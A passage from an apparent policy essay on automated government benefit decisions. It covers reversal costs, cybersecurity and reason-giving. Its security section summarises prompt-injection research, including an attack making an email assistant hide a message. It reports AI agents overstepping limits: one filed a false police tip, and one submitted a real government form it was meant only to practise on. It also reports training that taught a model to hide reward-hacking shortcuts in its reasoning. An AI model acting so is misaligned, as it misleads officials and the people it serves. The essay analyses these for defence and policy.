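Cuéllar claims that reversal is difficult, but governments do abandon automated systems. Texas ended its contract about 14 months after the pilot began, and Arkansas abandoned its system only under a court order. Legal challenges helped to end Michigan's automatic fraud findings after about two years and Australia's income averaging after about four.

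The largest costs came from the harm the systems had already done. Australia refunded A$746 million, and Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit. Ending the practice may have cost relatively little, because both governments could stop accusing people. A system that pays benefits is harder to switch off, because someone else has to start deciding the claims immediately. Texas was in that position, and its case most resembles the staffing example.

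These governments also acted fairly early. In the example, the agency still has 131 of its 200 adjudicators after four years. Few well-known reversals involve a system that had been deciding ordinary claims for ten or fifteen years. That could mean such reversals are very difficult, or that systems that old usually work well enough to keep.

The known cases are those that failed badly enough to reach a court or a newspaper. A system that wrongly refuses an extra 2 percent of claims might never cause a scandal, and then nobody would have to decide whether to keep it.

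A government may also end one use of a system and keep the rest. Michigan continued to use the MiDAS software for other work after 2015 and did not choose a supplier for its replacement until 2022. This makes reversal less drastic, because an agency can take back the decisions it most needs to control while the software continues to store files and send payments.

Stopping is easiest before anyone depends on the tool. VA had listed a program, Smart Ratings Recommendation, that would have proposed a disability rating for staff to approve. A spokesman told The War Horse that VA had paused it indefinitely. Raters had not yet learned to work with it, and none of the experienced ones had left because of it.

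### Can software keep what experts know?

Experts retire whether or not an agency buys software, and their spreadsheets usually leave with them. A tool trained on their work might preserve some of what they know. The question-drafting model that Magesh and colleagues trained on the work of Colorado's most experienced adjudicators may have done this, since it seemed to help the two weaker adjudicators in the trial catch up.

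This could make reversal cheaper. A beginner might learn faster from a tool that suggests what an expert would ask, particularly if she writes her own questions first and compares them with the tool's. In the staffing example, if the tool cut training costs from $200,000 to $100,000 a person, going back after ten years would cost $18 million and be worthwhile again.

Colorado also reduced its dependence on suppliers. The researchers used models that anyone can download and ran them inside the state's own secure system. A supplier can't withdraw a model that the agency already holds, although the agency still needs someone who can retrain it when the law changes.

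However, the model learned less than the experts knew. The old files contained the questions adjudicators had asked but not the instructions that would lead a model to draft them, so the researchers had other language models write a plausible instruction for each set of questions. An experienced adjudicator can explain why she asked about staffing levels on a night shift, and can stop asking if a new regulation makes the answer irrelevant. The files don't contain that explanation, so any explanation from a model trained on them is a guess.

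The researchers also left out claims from before 2022, because those from the height of the pandemic were unusual. That was reasonable for a tool meant for normal times. But in the next emergency, the agency would need to know how its staff handled claims during the pandemic, and the tool has no examples from that period. Some adjudicators who worked through it may still be at the agency, unless they have all been let go.

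An agency could keep some of that knowledge by having people decide a random tenth of its cases without the tool. In the staffing example, this would take about 20 adjudicators. They would continue to see ordinary claims, and the agency could use their decisions to check the tool and train it further. But they couldn't take over if the system suddenly failed. Even if every adjudicator trained one newcomer every two years, and the newcomers then did the same, the agency would have only 160 adjudicators after six years.

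## Cybersecurity risks of automated decisions

A decision system may also fail suddenly because someone has attacked it. An attacker can steal an agency's case files, stop its work or change its decisions.

Theft is the best documented of these harms. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) disclosed that intruders had copied background-check files on about 21.5 million people. Officials used such files to decide who could hold a security clearance, which is a form of adjudication. In August 2025 the US federal courts announced extra protection for sensitive documents after attacks on their electronic case system. But intruders can steal a digital file whether a person or a program decides the case. Delegation adds to this risk mainly when an agency collects or links more data for the software to use.

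In 2025, Britain's Legal Aid Agency, which decides who gets public help with legal costs, found that intruders had copied applicants' records going back more than a decade. It shut down its online services for months, while staff and lawyers kept cases moving through emergency procedures. An agency that had let its number of experienced adjudicators fall from 200 to 70 would find it much harder to keep cases moving this way.

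Delegation matters most for security when an attacker wants to change decisions. An attacker would have to corrupt or deceive many officials to change thousands of their decisions, but may need to alter only one number in a program to do the same. In the earlier fraud example, lowering the threshold made the model flag five times as many honest claims. If an attacker lowered it, the change would apply to every later case, and the letters would look the same as before.

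Agencies have missed faults that nobody was hiding, as VA did with its automated death-benefit decisions. They would probably have more trouble finding a rule that an intruder had tried to conceal.

### Where an attacker could change a decision

| Point of exposure | Decisions at risk | Why staff might miss a change |
|---|---|---|
| Stored facts about a person | That person's case | The file looks complete |
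| Training data | Every case after the next retraining | The model still seems to work normally |
| Rules and thresholds | Every later case they apply to | Each letter looks normal |
| Model file | Every later case | There is no written rule to compare with the statute |
| Supplier's software | Cases at every agency that uses it | The change arrives as an ordinary update |
| Documents from applicants | Usually one case | The official may read only a summary |

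Tampering with training data has the longest-lasting effects. If someone falsifies old case files, the model learns from them the next time engineers retrain it. Correcting the files afterwards doesn't change the model, so the agency must also retrain it or go back to an earlier version.

Attackers can also reach an agency through its suppliers, even if the agency checks its own staff and computers carefully. The intruders who breached the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) used a contractor's login. In 2020, other intruders hid code in an update to SolarWinds network software. About 18,000 customers received the update, and the intruders broke into nine federal agencies.

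### Instructions hidden in an applicant's documents

The last row of the table has become more important with language models. An older program that extracts a date of birth from a form ignores everything else. A language model processes both the agency's instructions and the applicant's documents as text, and may not distinguish between them. If a medical report contains an instruction to treat the claim as proven, the model might follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

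*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports on a public competition to find such attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the model did something harmful and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the attack had to make an email assistant mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. An agency's model could be made to leave an unfavourable medical report out of a summary in the same way. The official would then be missing evidence, like the VA rater whose sheet lacked a blood-pressure reading, but in this case someone would have caused the omission deliberately.

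About 3 percent of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus failed at least once in 13 of its 37 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they were trying to cause. A benefits applicant wouldn't usually know how the agency had instructed its model.

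*INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests published in October, reports a higher success rate than the competition. With no added defences, 19.6 percent of attack runs succeeded according to an AI judge, and 15.4 percent according to a simpler automatic check. The competition's rate is probably lower partly because it counted every rough first attempt and required concealment. Both studies used models weaker than the best available now, so neither shows how often an attack would work on a tool an agency bought today.

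A low success rate may also understate the risk, because applicants can copy attacks that work. If 3,000 of an agency's 3 million applicants each wrote their own hidden instruction, between 15 and 255 would succeed at the competition's rates. But when the researchers repeated attacks that had already worked on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If all 3,000 applicants copied one such text from a website, about 1,500 might succeed. One template in the competition needed only small changes to work in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

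Better training seems to help. When the researchers tried 2,679 previously successful attacks on other models, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Separate defences have a worse record. In a 2025 paper that Dziemian and colleagues cite, Nasr and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Attack success rates against many of these defences had originally been reported as close to zero.

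An agency can defend itself better by limiting what the model can do. It could let the model copy only dates and amounts into fixed fields, and leave the decision to written rules. A hidden instruction might still make the model enter a false date, but it couldn't approve the claim, and the agency could check the date against another record. This defence works less well when the model has to judge how badly a spinal injury limits someone, because no single field holds the answer.

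Getting documents directly from their source also helps. Margarita Devlin, the VA benefits official, told Congress that once a veteran signs a release, the department's systems can collect private medical records directly, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. The veteran then never handles the file, but the hospital's computers become another place where someone could alter it.

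### Sixty days of altered decisions

Suppose an agency decides 3 million claims a year, about as many compensation and pension claims as VA processed in fiscal year 2025. An intruder changes a rule so that 1 percent of outcomes come out wrong, and nobody notices for 60 days:

3,000,000 × 60/365 × 0.01 ≈ 4,900

If an intrusion went undetected for sixty days, the agency would have about 4,900 wrong decisions to find and reopen, and each extra day would add about 82. Sixty days is not an especially pessimistic assumption, since the intruders at the U.S. Office of Personnel Management (OPM) were in its network for almost a year before anyone found them.

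Ordinary quality checks could easily miss an intruder who alters 1 percent of an agency's decisions. If the agency normally gets 10 percent of decisions wrong, and the intruder alters only decisions that would have been right, the error rate rises to 11 percent. A random check of 1,000 decisions would then find about 110 errors instead of 100. But chance alone often produces anything from 81 to 119, so 110 would look normal. The agency would need to check about 6,000 decisions to have a good chance of noticing the difference.

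Once the agency knows about the attack, it still has to find the affected claims. The table assumes that a person needs an hour to recheck a claim and works 1,500 hours a year.

| What the agency knows | Claims to recheck | Years of one person's work |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dates of the attack | 493,000 | 329 |
| The attack affected one medical condition, found in 5% of claims | 24,700 | 16 |
| Exactly which claims changed | 4,900 | 3 |

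With software, the agency could avoid most of this work. It could run the same 300 test claims every morning and compare the answers with the previous day's. If the test claims are a random sample and the intruder's rule changes 1 percent of outcomes, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one answer will change on the first day. The agency could then run all the recent claims through a clean copy of the software to see which outcomes differ, which it could not do with 500 officials.

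Comparing a system's decisions on test claims with those of a clean copy of the software won't reliably reveal tampering. An intruder who can read the test claims can avoid changing their results, and a rule aimed at a few hundred people probably won't affect any of the test claims. A language model may also give different answers on different days without any attack. If the intruder changed the facts in the files, the clean copy would reach the same wrong result.

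Identifying the affected claims is not enough to correct them, because some people will have received money in good faith. After a bribery scandal, the Social Security Administration reopened the cases of more than 1,500 disability claimants whose lawyer had submitted false medical evidence. It refused to let them contest the finding that their evidence was fraudulent, and in 2018 a federal appeals court held that this denied them due process. An agency reopening 4,900 altered decisions would have to give each person notice and a chance to reply.

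### AI agents on government websites

An agency can also receive false information from software that nobody meant to use against it. One possible source is AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for people, such as filling in forms on websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which the company's own agents took actions they shouldn't have, some of them on US government sites.

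In one test, the company told its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to invent sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms, according to PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It sent a tip claiming to remember someone matching the description near the scene, though the page described no suspect.

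The police website's records show the tip marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay "unacceptable", although they had not known about the tip themselves until the company contacted them.

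Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*. All were incomplete, and the department processed none. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in another case, a research model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form submitted the real one after the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

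Anthropic says these cases had minimal effects, and there is no sign that any changed an agency's decision. But incomplete visa applications are easy to reject. A complete one with a plausible wrong answer might get much further, particularly if software can grant it without an official.

The PhillyVoice article, by a law professor, warns that if agents carry out a million tasks a day and make a serious mistake once in 10,000, they will make 100 such mistakes daily, some of them in applications for benefits. Even if all 3 million of a single agency's claimants used agents with that error rate, the agency would receive about 300 faulty applications a year, probably far fewer than the mistakes its own staff make. But the real error rate could be much higher, and one popular agent might make the same mistake for everyone who uses it.

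According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the US government now requires AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents. This should help agencies find false submissions sooner, but companies can only report the ones they notice.

### Has anyone tampered with an automated decision system?

There appears to be no publicly known case of an outsider secretly changing the rules or model of an automated adjudication system to alter its decisions. Such attacks may be rare because criminals can sell stolen files or demand a ransom for a frozen system, whereas changing a benefits rule mostly moves money to strangers. It is also possible that agencies have not detected or announced them.

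People have falsified the facts that such systems rely on. Several employees of California's motor vehicle department were convicted in federal court after taking bribes to alter its database, so that applicants for lorry licences appeared to have passed tests they had not passed. During the pandemic, criminals used stolen identities to claim unemployment benefits. They did not need to break into the software, because it would accept false claims. The Government Accountability Office estimated total fraud in those programmes at between $100 billion and $135 billion. Theft of personal details from case files can therefore lead to wrong decisions later, perhaps at a different agency.

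### Bribed judges and old computers

Human adjudication has security problems too. David Daugherty, a Social Security judge in West Virginia, took more than $600,000 in cash bribes from a lawyer and decided about 3,100 of the lawyer's clients' disability cases between 2004 and 2011. In the example above, altered software would produce about 3,100 wrong decisions in 38 days. Daugherty's colleagues could see that he was taking one lawyer's cases for himself, and two employees in his office raised concerns years before the agency acted. An intruder might leave no such pattern for an ordinary employee to notice.

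Keeping an old system is not safe either. The Government Accountability Office's 2019 review of ageing federal systems found that several were running with known security weaknesses. After the 2015 breach at the Office of Personnel Management, its director told Congress that some of the agency's systems were too old to support encryption, which would have made stolen files unreadable without a key. A Homeland Security official replied that encryption wouldn't have helped in that case, because the intruders had valid logins. A new system can fail in the same way if an agency is careless about who has access.

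New software can record who changed a rule, when, and which cases the change affected, whereas a bribed official leaves only decisions that each look like a matter of judgment. These records help only if an intruder can't edit them, so the agency should store them where the people who run the decision system can't access them. It should also require two people to approve any rule change. With these precautions, a well-run program may well be harder to corrupt unnoticed than a large office of human officials, although a successful attack on it could do more damage.

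### Security in the agency's calculation and in court

Cuéllar's warning that agencies may leave out risks they can't quantify applies beyond benefits decisions. In The Regulatory Review, he gives the example of the Environmental Protection Agency using more sensors and software to choose which polluters to pursue. The air might become cleaner, but attackers could interfere with enforcement or even use the system to damage industrial plants. The agency would count the cleaner air in its calculation but might leave out the risk of attack.

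An agency can estimate the cost of an attack and compare safeguards without knowing how likely an attack is. Suppose its software saves $10 million a year. Rechecking all 493,000 claims after the 60-day attack, at $60 each, would cost about $30 million. If each wrong decision also did $5,000 of harm, the total would be about $54 million. The software would be worth having unless such attacks happened more than about once in five years. A system with daily test claims and a clean copy would be much safer, because the agency might find the attack after one day and recheck only 82 claims, for a total cost, including harm, of about $415,000.

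Courts could press agencies to do this work. A federal court can set aside an agency's action as "arbitrary and capricious", and the Supreme Court held in 1983 that an action fails this test if the agency entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem. Cuéllar suggests in another essay for The Regulatory Review that courts may be able to consider an agency's attention to security risks in this kind of review. A judge could ask whether the agency had considered the possibility of an attack before it replaced its examiners, and whether it had a sensible plan for finding and correcting altered decisions, without having to estimate how likely an attack was.

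The warehouse worker with the damaged spine would have difficulty raising this in her own appeal. The court would mainly look at the evidence in her file, which wouldn't show that someone had changed a threshold. The agency would also resist publishing documents that describe its security weaknesses, though a judge could read them in private. And a court might treat the purchase of software as an internal matter that it has no power to review. A challenge would have a better chance if the agency had adopted the system through a public rule, because the agency would then have had to publish its reasons and answer significant objections, including those about security.

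## Self-modifying systems and the duty to give reasons

Agencies must give reasons for their public rules and for most decisions about individuals. VA's automated death-benefit letters left out required findings, but VA could plan to add them because its software applied written rules. If a system changes its own standard, the agency may not know which standard the system applied on the day it decided someone's case.

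### What reasons are for

Suppose Social Security refuses a warehouse worker's disability claim because her records don't show how long she can sit. If the refusal letter gives that reason, she can ask her doctor to measure it before she appeals.

A court also needs to know the reason for a decision. The American rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery*. A utility company's managers had bought shares during its reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, relying on earlier court rulings about managers' duties, refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other investors. In 1943 the Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the order, and it refused to look for a better ground itself. The Commission then reached the same result based on its own experience with reorganisations, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

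The managers lost anyway, but on a ground that the agency had openly adopted. Under *Chenery*, courts judge an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave for it. Caputo reads the case as requiring agencies to state their true reasons instead of inventing plausible ones later.

European Union law derives a similar duty from the right to go to court. According to Nederland Rechtsstaat, a Dutch website on constitutional law, the EU's Court of Justice has consistently held that people need reasons to use their right to an effective remedy. Someone who has no indication that a decision was unlawful or arbitrary can't do much to challenge it.

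Reasons also commit the agency to treating similar people alike. If it grants one claim because the claimant can't sit for more than 20 minutes, the next person with that limit can expect the same result. And if thousands of letters mention the 20-minute limit, legislators and journalists can debate whether it is the right one. Bell (2021) says the core values of administrative law include judging people by announced criteria and letting outsiders review the result. Bell expects the opacity of machine learning to restrict agencies' most ambitious uses of it, at least for now.

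### How a standard can change in use

A machine-learning model contains numbers called weights, which determine how much each piece of information counts. In a fixed model, they stay the same until staff install a new version. Other systems change more often, and some could alter other parts of themselves as well as their weights.

| Type of system | What changes | What the agency needs in order to know the standard on a given day |
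|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | Nothing between versions | A copy of the model |
| Periodic retraining | The weights, perhaps every three months | A copy of every version |
| Continuous adjustment | Weights or thresholds, perhaps after every case | A record of every adjustment |
| Software that rewrites its own code | Possibly the rules, the inputs and the way it learns | Every version of the code, and someone who can work out what each one does |

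A system can adjust continuously without advanced AI. Suppose a fraud team can review 500 claims a day, so its software flags the 500 with the highest risk scores. Nobody chooses the threshold, which depends on the other claims made that day. A claim that scores 0.71 might be flagged on a quiet Tuesday but not on a busy Monday.

Software that rewrites its own code is the hardest type to account for. Cuéllar warned in The Regulatory Review that its long-term effects would be hard to predict, and might range from subtle changes in function to unexpectedly rapid growth in what it can analyse. There appears to be no public example of an agency using such software to decide cases. But an agency could come close unintentionally if a language model drafted changes to the rules and a busy official approved them unread.

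### The same file in March and June

Suppose an agency retrains its disability model every three months and grants claims that score at least 0.60. The model gives every claim a starting score and adds points for evidence. One claimant's file contains a scan and a statement from her doctor.

| | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Scan | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Doctor's statement | 0.12 | 0.07 |
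| Total | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Result | Granted | Refused |

In March the agency would have granted a woman's claim and explained in its letter that the medical evidence showed she couldn't work full time. In June it refuses her claim on the same file, explaining that the evidence doesn't show this. Both letters cite the same criterion, and neither mentions that doctors' statements now count for less.

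The June letter doesn't help her contest the decision. She might pay for another scan, although the one she has still counts as much as before. She would do better to argue that the agency should take her doctor's statement more seriously because the doctor has treated her for ten years, but she has no reason to think of this.

A court may not notice anything wrong either. It would ask whether the file contains enough evidence to support the refusal, and a borderline file could easily support either result. The agency has given a ground it can defend, so the decision looks acceptable under *Chenery*, even though that ground doesn't explain why the answer changed.

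The agency has also treated two identical files differently, though the repeated wording makes its decisions look consistent. No one has debated whether doctors' statements should count for less. American agencies may change their policies, but the Supreme Court held in 2009 that an agency must show that it knows it is changing position and has good reasons for doing so. In this case, the agency may not know that its position has changed.

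The June version may still be the better one. Perhaps some clinics had started signing the same statement for everyone, and the retrained model rightly gave clinic statements less weight. That would be a good reason for the change, and the agency could defend it in public if it knew about it.

The agency could easily miss the change if it watched only its approval rate. Suppose it runs 1,000 files through both versions. The March version grants 600. The June version refuses 40 of those files but grants 35 that the March version refused, for a total of 595. The approval rate falls by half a percentage point, although 75 people in 1,000 would receive a different answer.

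### Freezing assets under a moving threshold

Cuéllar's example of a programme that freezes organisations' assets has the same problem. Suppose a statute allows a freeze when there are reasonable grounds to suspect that an organisation finances violence, and the agency's lawyers decide that a score of 80 meets this test. The algorithm then gives more weight to transfers through a particular bank, because several organisations whose assets it froze earlier had used that bank. A charity that scored 74 in spring scores 83 in autumn without doing anything new. The agency still justifies the freeze by citing the statute and the threshold of 80, but it no longer means what the lawyers thought it did when they chose it.

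Cuéllar proposes that, when courts decide whether an agency acted arbitrarily, they compare its explanation with the analytical technique it actually used. In the charity's case, a judge would ask what had raised the score and whether that was a lawful ground for suspicion.

American courts have been reluctant to look beyond an agency's explanation of its decision. In *Morgan v. United States*, a dispute over maximum rates at the Kansas City stockyards, the Supreme Court refused to probe how the Secretary of Agriculture had reached his conclusions, provided he had held the required hearing. Since then, courts have generally presumed that officials do their work properly. Cuéllar suggests adjusting this presumption so that officials who rely on a technique they don't fully understand must recognise its risks. He concedes that it is difficult to decide how much internal material a challenger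 should be able to demand.

The reasons for not questioning the Secretary about his private thoughts apply less strongly to software. Such questioning might discourage frank advice, and he may not remember his thoughts accurately. A model's weights on a given day are numbers in a file, which can be examined if someone kept it. A supplier may object that the weights are trade secrets, but *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) suggests that courts could order confidential disclosure to the judge and the challenger's experts.

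### The Dutch childcare-benefits case

For most of the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in claims for childcare benefits. It gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. Civil servants reviewed the flagged claims, but the authority didn't tell them why a family had received its score. More than 26,000 families faced false accusations. *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* (Cofone, 2026) draws on this case and argues that AI can make it harder for an agency to defend the reasoning behind its decisions but doesn't relieve it of the duty to do so.

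The case shows why a human reviewer isn't enough. An official who receives only a score can't tell the family what they are suspected of. She can search the file for something suspicious, and if she searches long enough she will probably find a missing receipt or a date that doesn't match. That becomes the official reason, though the family came under suspicion for something else.

The Dutch case is much weaker evidence about self-modification. Cofone calls the algorithm "self-learning", which can mean either that a model learned its weights from past cases, as every machine-learning model does, or that it kept adjusting itself in use. It is unclear how far the Dutch system kept adjusting itself. A fixed model that counted dual nationality against people and gave reviewers no reasons could have done the same harm.

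The software was only one of the causes. According to BTW Media, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that parents had no real chance against a system shaped by rigid legislation and a harsh administrative approach. The inquiry also found that authorities had hidden information or misled parliament, according to material published by the Maryland General Assembly. The government resigned over the scandal, and in December 2021 the Dutch data protection agency fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory data processing. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe use the term "digital cages" in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* for information systems that shut people out in this way.

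Many Dutch scholars responded by calling for more individual treatment. In *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*, Ranchordas (2024) thinks this is unrealistic as a general remedy because it conflicts with consistency and efficiency. Ranchordas would reserve tailor-made solutions for exceptional cases. Fairness for everyone else then depends on the ordinary standard, so the agency needs to know what that standard is.

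### Can software supply the missing reasons?

One way engineers explain a model's score after the fact is to change or remove each piece of evidence and see how the score moves. For the June file, this would show that the scan added 0.20 and the doctor's statement 0.07. In most real models, the effect of one piece of evidence depends on the others. A doctor's statement might count for a lot when there is a scan and for very little when there isn't. The method therefore has to average over different combinations of evidence, and two reasonable ways of averaging can produce different explanations.

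Another method looks for the smallest change that would reverse the result. The claimant might learn from it that a specialist's report would have raised her score above 0.60, information she needs for an appeal. But both methods explain only one version of the model. Someone has to compare the June version with the March one to discover that her doctor's statement used to count for 0.12.

The agency may also be unable to use an accurate explanation. Bell points out that machine learning often relies on correlations that make no intuitive sense. If a model lowered the scores of people who submitted their forms at night, the agency would have to admit this in an honest letter, and a court would be unlikely to accept it as a ground for refusing a disability claim. The agency ought to fix the model then, but it might be tempted to find a better-sounding reason.

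Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) object in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* that research on these methods rarely considers the institution around the model. A list of the factors behind their score would have helped the Dutch parents only if the official reviewing their claim could have acted on it.

Language models make it easy to produce explanations that read well. A model that receives the file and the word "refused" can write a clear, polite letter about the weakest part of the evidence. If the refusal was based on a score calculated by another program, the model may have no information about what lowered that score. The explanation in the letter is then a guess, though the claimant will read it as the reason for the decision.

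An agency might instead have one language model reason in writing before deciding a case, and treat that reasoning as the explanation. Google has published evidence that such explanations can mislead. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about a training run in which the training process had access to the model's written reasoning and so could influence it. Google looked for shortcuts, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

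Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent during training, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The training apparently taught the model to mention its shortcuts less often without teaching it to stop taking them.

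This was a small run that wasn't part of any released model, and it can't show how often a model would omit something when deciding a benefits claim. Even at the end, nearly two-thirds of the model's shortcuts appeared in its written reasoning, so that reasoning is still worth reading. But an agency could easily cause the same problem. If its engineers penalised a fraud model every time its reasons mentioned nationality, its letters might become unobjectionable while its scores stayed just as discriminatory.

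They would do better to test the scores directly, by changing only the nationality on a file and running it again. Caputo recommends a similar check for invented rationales, and also recommends that each explanation cite specific evidence that someone can find in the record. If a letter gives the lack of a recent scan as the reason for a decision, the agency can add one to a copy of the file and run it again. If the score doesn't change, the stated reason is wrong.

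### Officials invent reasons too

Human explanations aren't fully reliable either. Caputo cites a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who concluded that people often can't accurately report what influenced their judgments. When an examiner refuses a disability claim, nobody can verify that the reasons she gives are the real ones, and she may not know whether they are.

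This comparison favours software in one respect. An agency can run a model on the same file 50 times, changing one fact each time, whereas an examiner can't decide a file again as if she had never seen it. But writing reasons can change an examiner's mind. She may get halfway through a refusal, find that the evidence doesn't support it, and grant the claim. A language model that drafts letters for another program's decisions can't do this unless the agency lets it send a case back.

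Coglianese would answer, as he did with the thermometer, that an agency can justify the system as a whole. *Algorithmic Reason-Giving, Arbitrary and Capricious Review* (2024) also emphasises the policies and procedures around an agency's algorithms, and calls for agencies to be open about how they deal with biased data. In the June example, the agency might publish test results showing that the new version agrees with a panel of careful examiners in 94 percent of cases, compared with 92 percent for the old one. Those results would be a good reason to adopt the new version, and a court or legislator could examine them.

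Reasons for the whole system wouldn't tell a refused claimant what to bring to her appeal. They may be enough for something like Social Security's Quick Disability Determinations, which only moves strong claims forward in the queue, but a person who loses her income needs reasons for the decision in her own case.

Caputo goes further and argues that AI could make agencies easier to scrutinise. Many refusal letters are boilerplate that cites obscure criteria. A language model with access to the file and the findings could explain which jobs the agency thinks the claimant can still do, and what evidence would show otherwise. Other AI systems could check every decision for inconsistencies, whereas most decisions today get no outside check.

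This would be a great improvement if the explanations were true. *The Automated State* (2024) describes critics who fear the opposite, a secret state that uses opaque and often proprietary systems to take away people's rights without adequate reasons. The same model could lead to either outcome, depending on what the agency records and who it allows to see those records.

Caputo proposes that courts presume the technical side of a decision reasonable if the agency has audited its system properly, with independent verification. Claimants could still win by identifying a specific flaw. The danger is that everyone trusts a bad audit, as happened with Robodebt's business rules and VA's blood-pressure sheets. Caputo also accepts that his plan depends on cost. He writes that if auditing costs rise as fast as the systems' complexity, the new paperwork will be just another layer of bureaucracy.

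### Frozen versions, change records and replay

The simplest remedy is to freeze the model between releases, keep every version, and record what each release changed, why, and who approved it. To replay an old decision, the agency also needs the file as it stood that day, the threshold, any instructions given to a language model, and a note of what the official saw and did. BTW Media argues that a lasting repair of the Dutch system requires decisions that can be replayed this way. Calo and Citron found that the lack of such records made automated decisions in America hard to challenge.

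With these records, the agency could run the June claimant's file through the March version, get 0.62, see that her doctor's statement made the difference, and tell her so in her letter. It could also send an examiner every file on which the two versions disagree. In the earlier example, that would be a manageable 75 cases in 1,000, and a second look is most likely to matter in those cases.

Replay would also help with remedies. Caputo notes that cancelling every decision made by a faulty system could leave millions of people with unsettled cases, including many the fault didn't affect. If the agency can rerun the old cases, as it might after an attack, a court could order it to reopen only those where the result changes.

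Some releases amount to changes in the law and need more than a note in a file. Caputo suggests asking whether an update significantly alters outcomes, the factors behind them, the effects on different groups, or the system's basic design. The agency would set thresholds for some of these in advance and test the old and new versions on the same cases. It would be wise to count the cases that the two versions decide differently, because the approval rate alone would not have shown the difference between March and June.

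He is less clear about what should happen next. In one passage he asks the agency to give notice and explain the expected effects, which he calls less onerous than full public consultation. In another he argues that a change to the standard amounts to amending the rule and should follow the ordinary amendment procedure. That procedure can take years, and an agency that had to follow it every quarter would probably stop improving its model. Notice and an explanation seem enough for most retraining, with full consultation for changes that a legislator would recognise as a new policy.

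Replay also has technical limits. A language model's answers can vary from day to day, and a supplier may withdraw the version an agency used last year. Colorado avoided the second problem by running downloadable models on its own system. An agency must also protect the stored files, which contain a great deal of medical and financial information. Finally, replay tests only whether a system would give the same answer again, so a system that consistently applies a discriminatory rule would pass.

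Freezing a model also makes it slower to adapt. Caputo's example is a model trained on disability claims from before the pandemic, which may do badly on claims involving long COVID. Cuéllar thought systems that learn in use might avoid some of the expense and failure common in government computer projects and come closer to the skill of a person who knows how the agency works.

The loss can be small if releases are reasonably frequent. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year, and a new version of its system is wrong in 5 percent of cases. The error rate then rises by 0.25 percentage points a month as the world changes. Each retraining brings it back to 5 percent and costs $200,000 in testing and documentation.

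| Retraining | Average error rate | Wrong decisions a year | Cost of releases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 6.5% | 6,500 | $0.2 million |
| Every three months | 5.375% | 5,375 | $0.8 million |
| Every month | 5.125% | 5,125 | $2.4 million |

Moving from yearly to quarterly releases prevents 1,125 wrong decisions at about $530 each, which is cheap if a wrong decision can leave someone unable to pay her rent. Moving from quarterly to monthly prevents only another 250, at $6,400 each. Continuous adjustment would prevent at most another 125, and nobody could test the standard before it applied to real people. The calculation assumes that retraining always helps, although a new version can introduce new faults. When something changes suddenly, such as when a new illness appears, the agency can send the affected claims to its staff until the next release.

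Fraud changes faster than back injuries, because people alter their behaviour to avoid detection. If the error rate rose by one percentage point a month, monthly releases would prevent 1,000 more wrong decisions than quarterly ones, at a cost of $1,600 for each one prevented, and might well be worth it. An agency could also separate choosing whom to investigate from deciding the case. In the asset-freezing programme, a model that adjusts every day could suggest which organisations investigators should look at, while a fixed, published standard determined whether to freeze anyone's money. The agency would still have to record why the model picked each organisation and tell the investigators. The Dutch tax authority did not give its reviewers this kind of explanation.

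## Laws meant to keep a human responsible

The Dutch tax authority had civil servants review the claims its algorithm flagged, and thousands of families still faced false accusations. Many laws nevertheless rely on a human reviewer as the main protection against bad software. Legislators and courts have tried several ways to make sure the reviewer really decides, but an agency can often appear to comply without changing how its staff handle cases.

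| Legal technique | What it requires | How an agency can appear to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on solely automated decisions (EU data protection law) | A person takes part in the decision | An official approves results unread |
| Duty of oversight (EU AI Act) | Trained people can override the system | Staff have certificates and an override button they never use |
| Safeguards for high-impact tools (US memorandum) | Impact assessments, training and appeals | The agency classes the tool as not high-impact |
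| Reserved decisions (US merit staffing) | A civil servant decides | A civil servant signs what a contractor's software produced |
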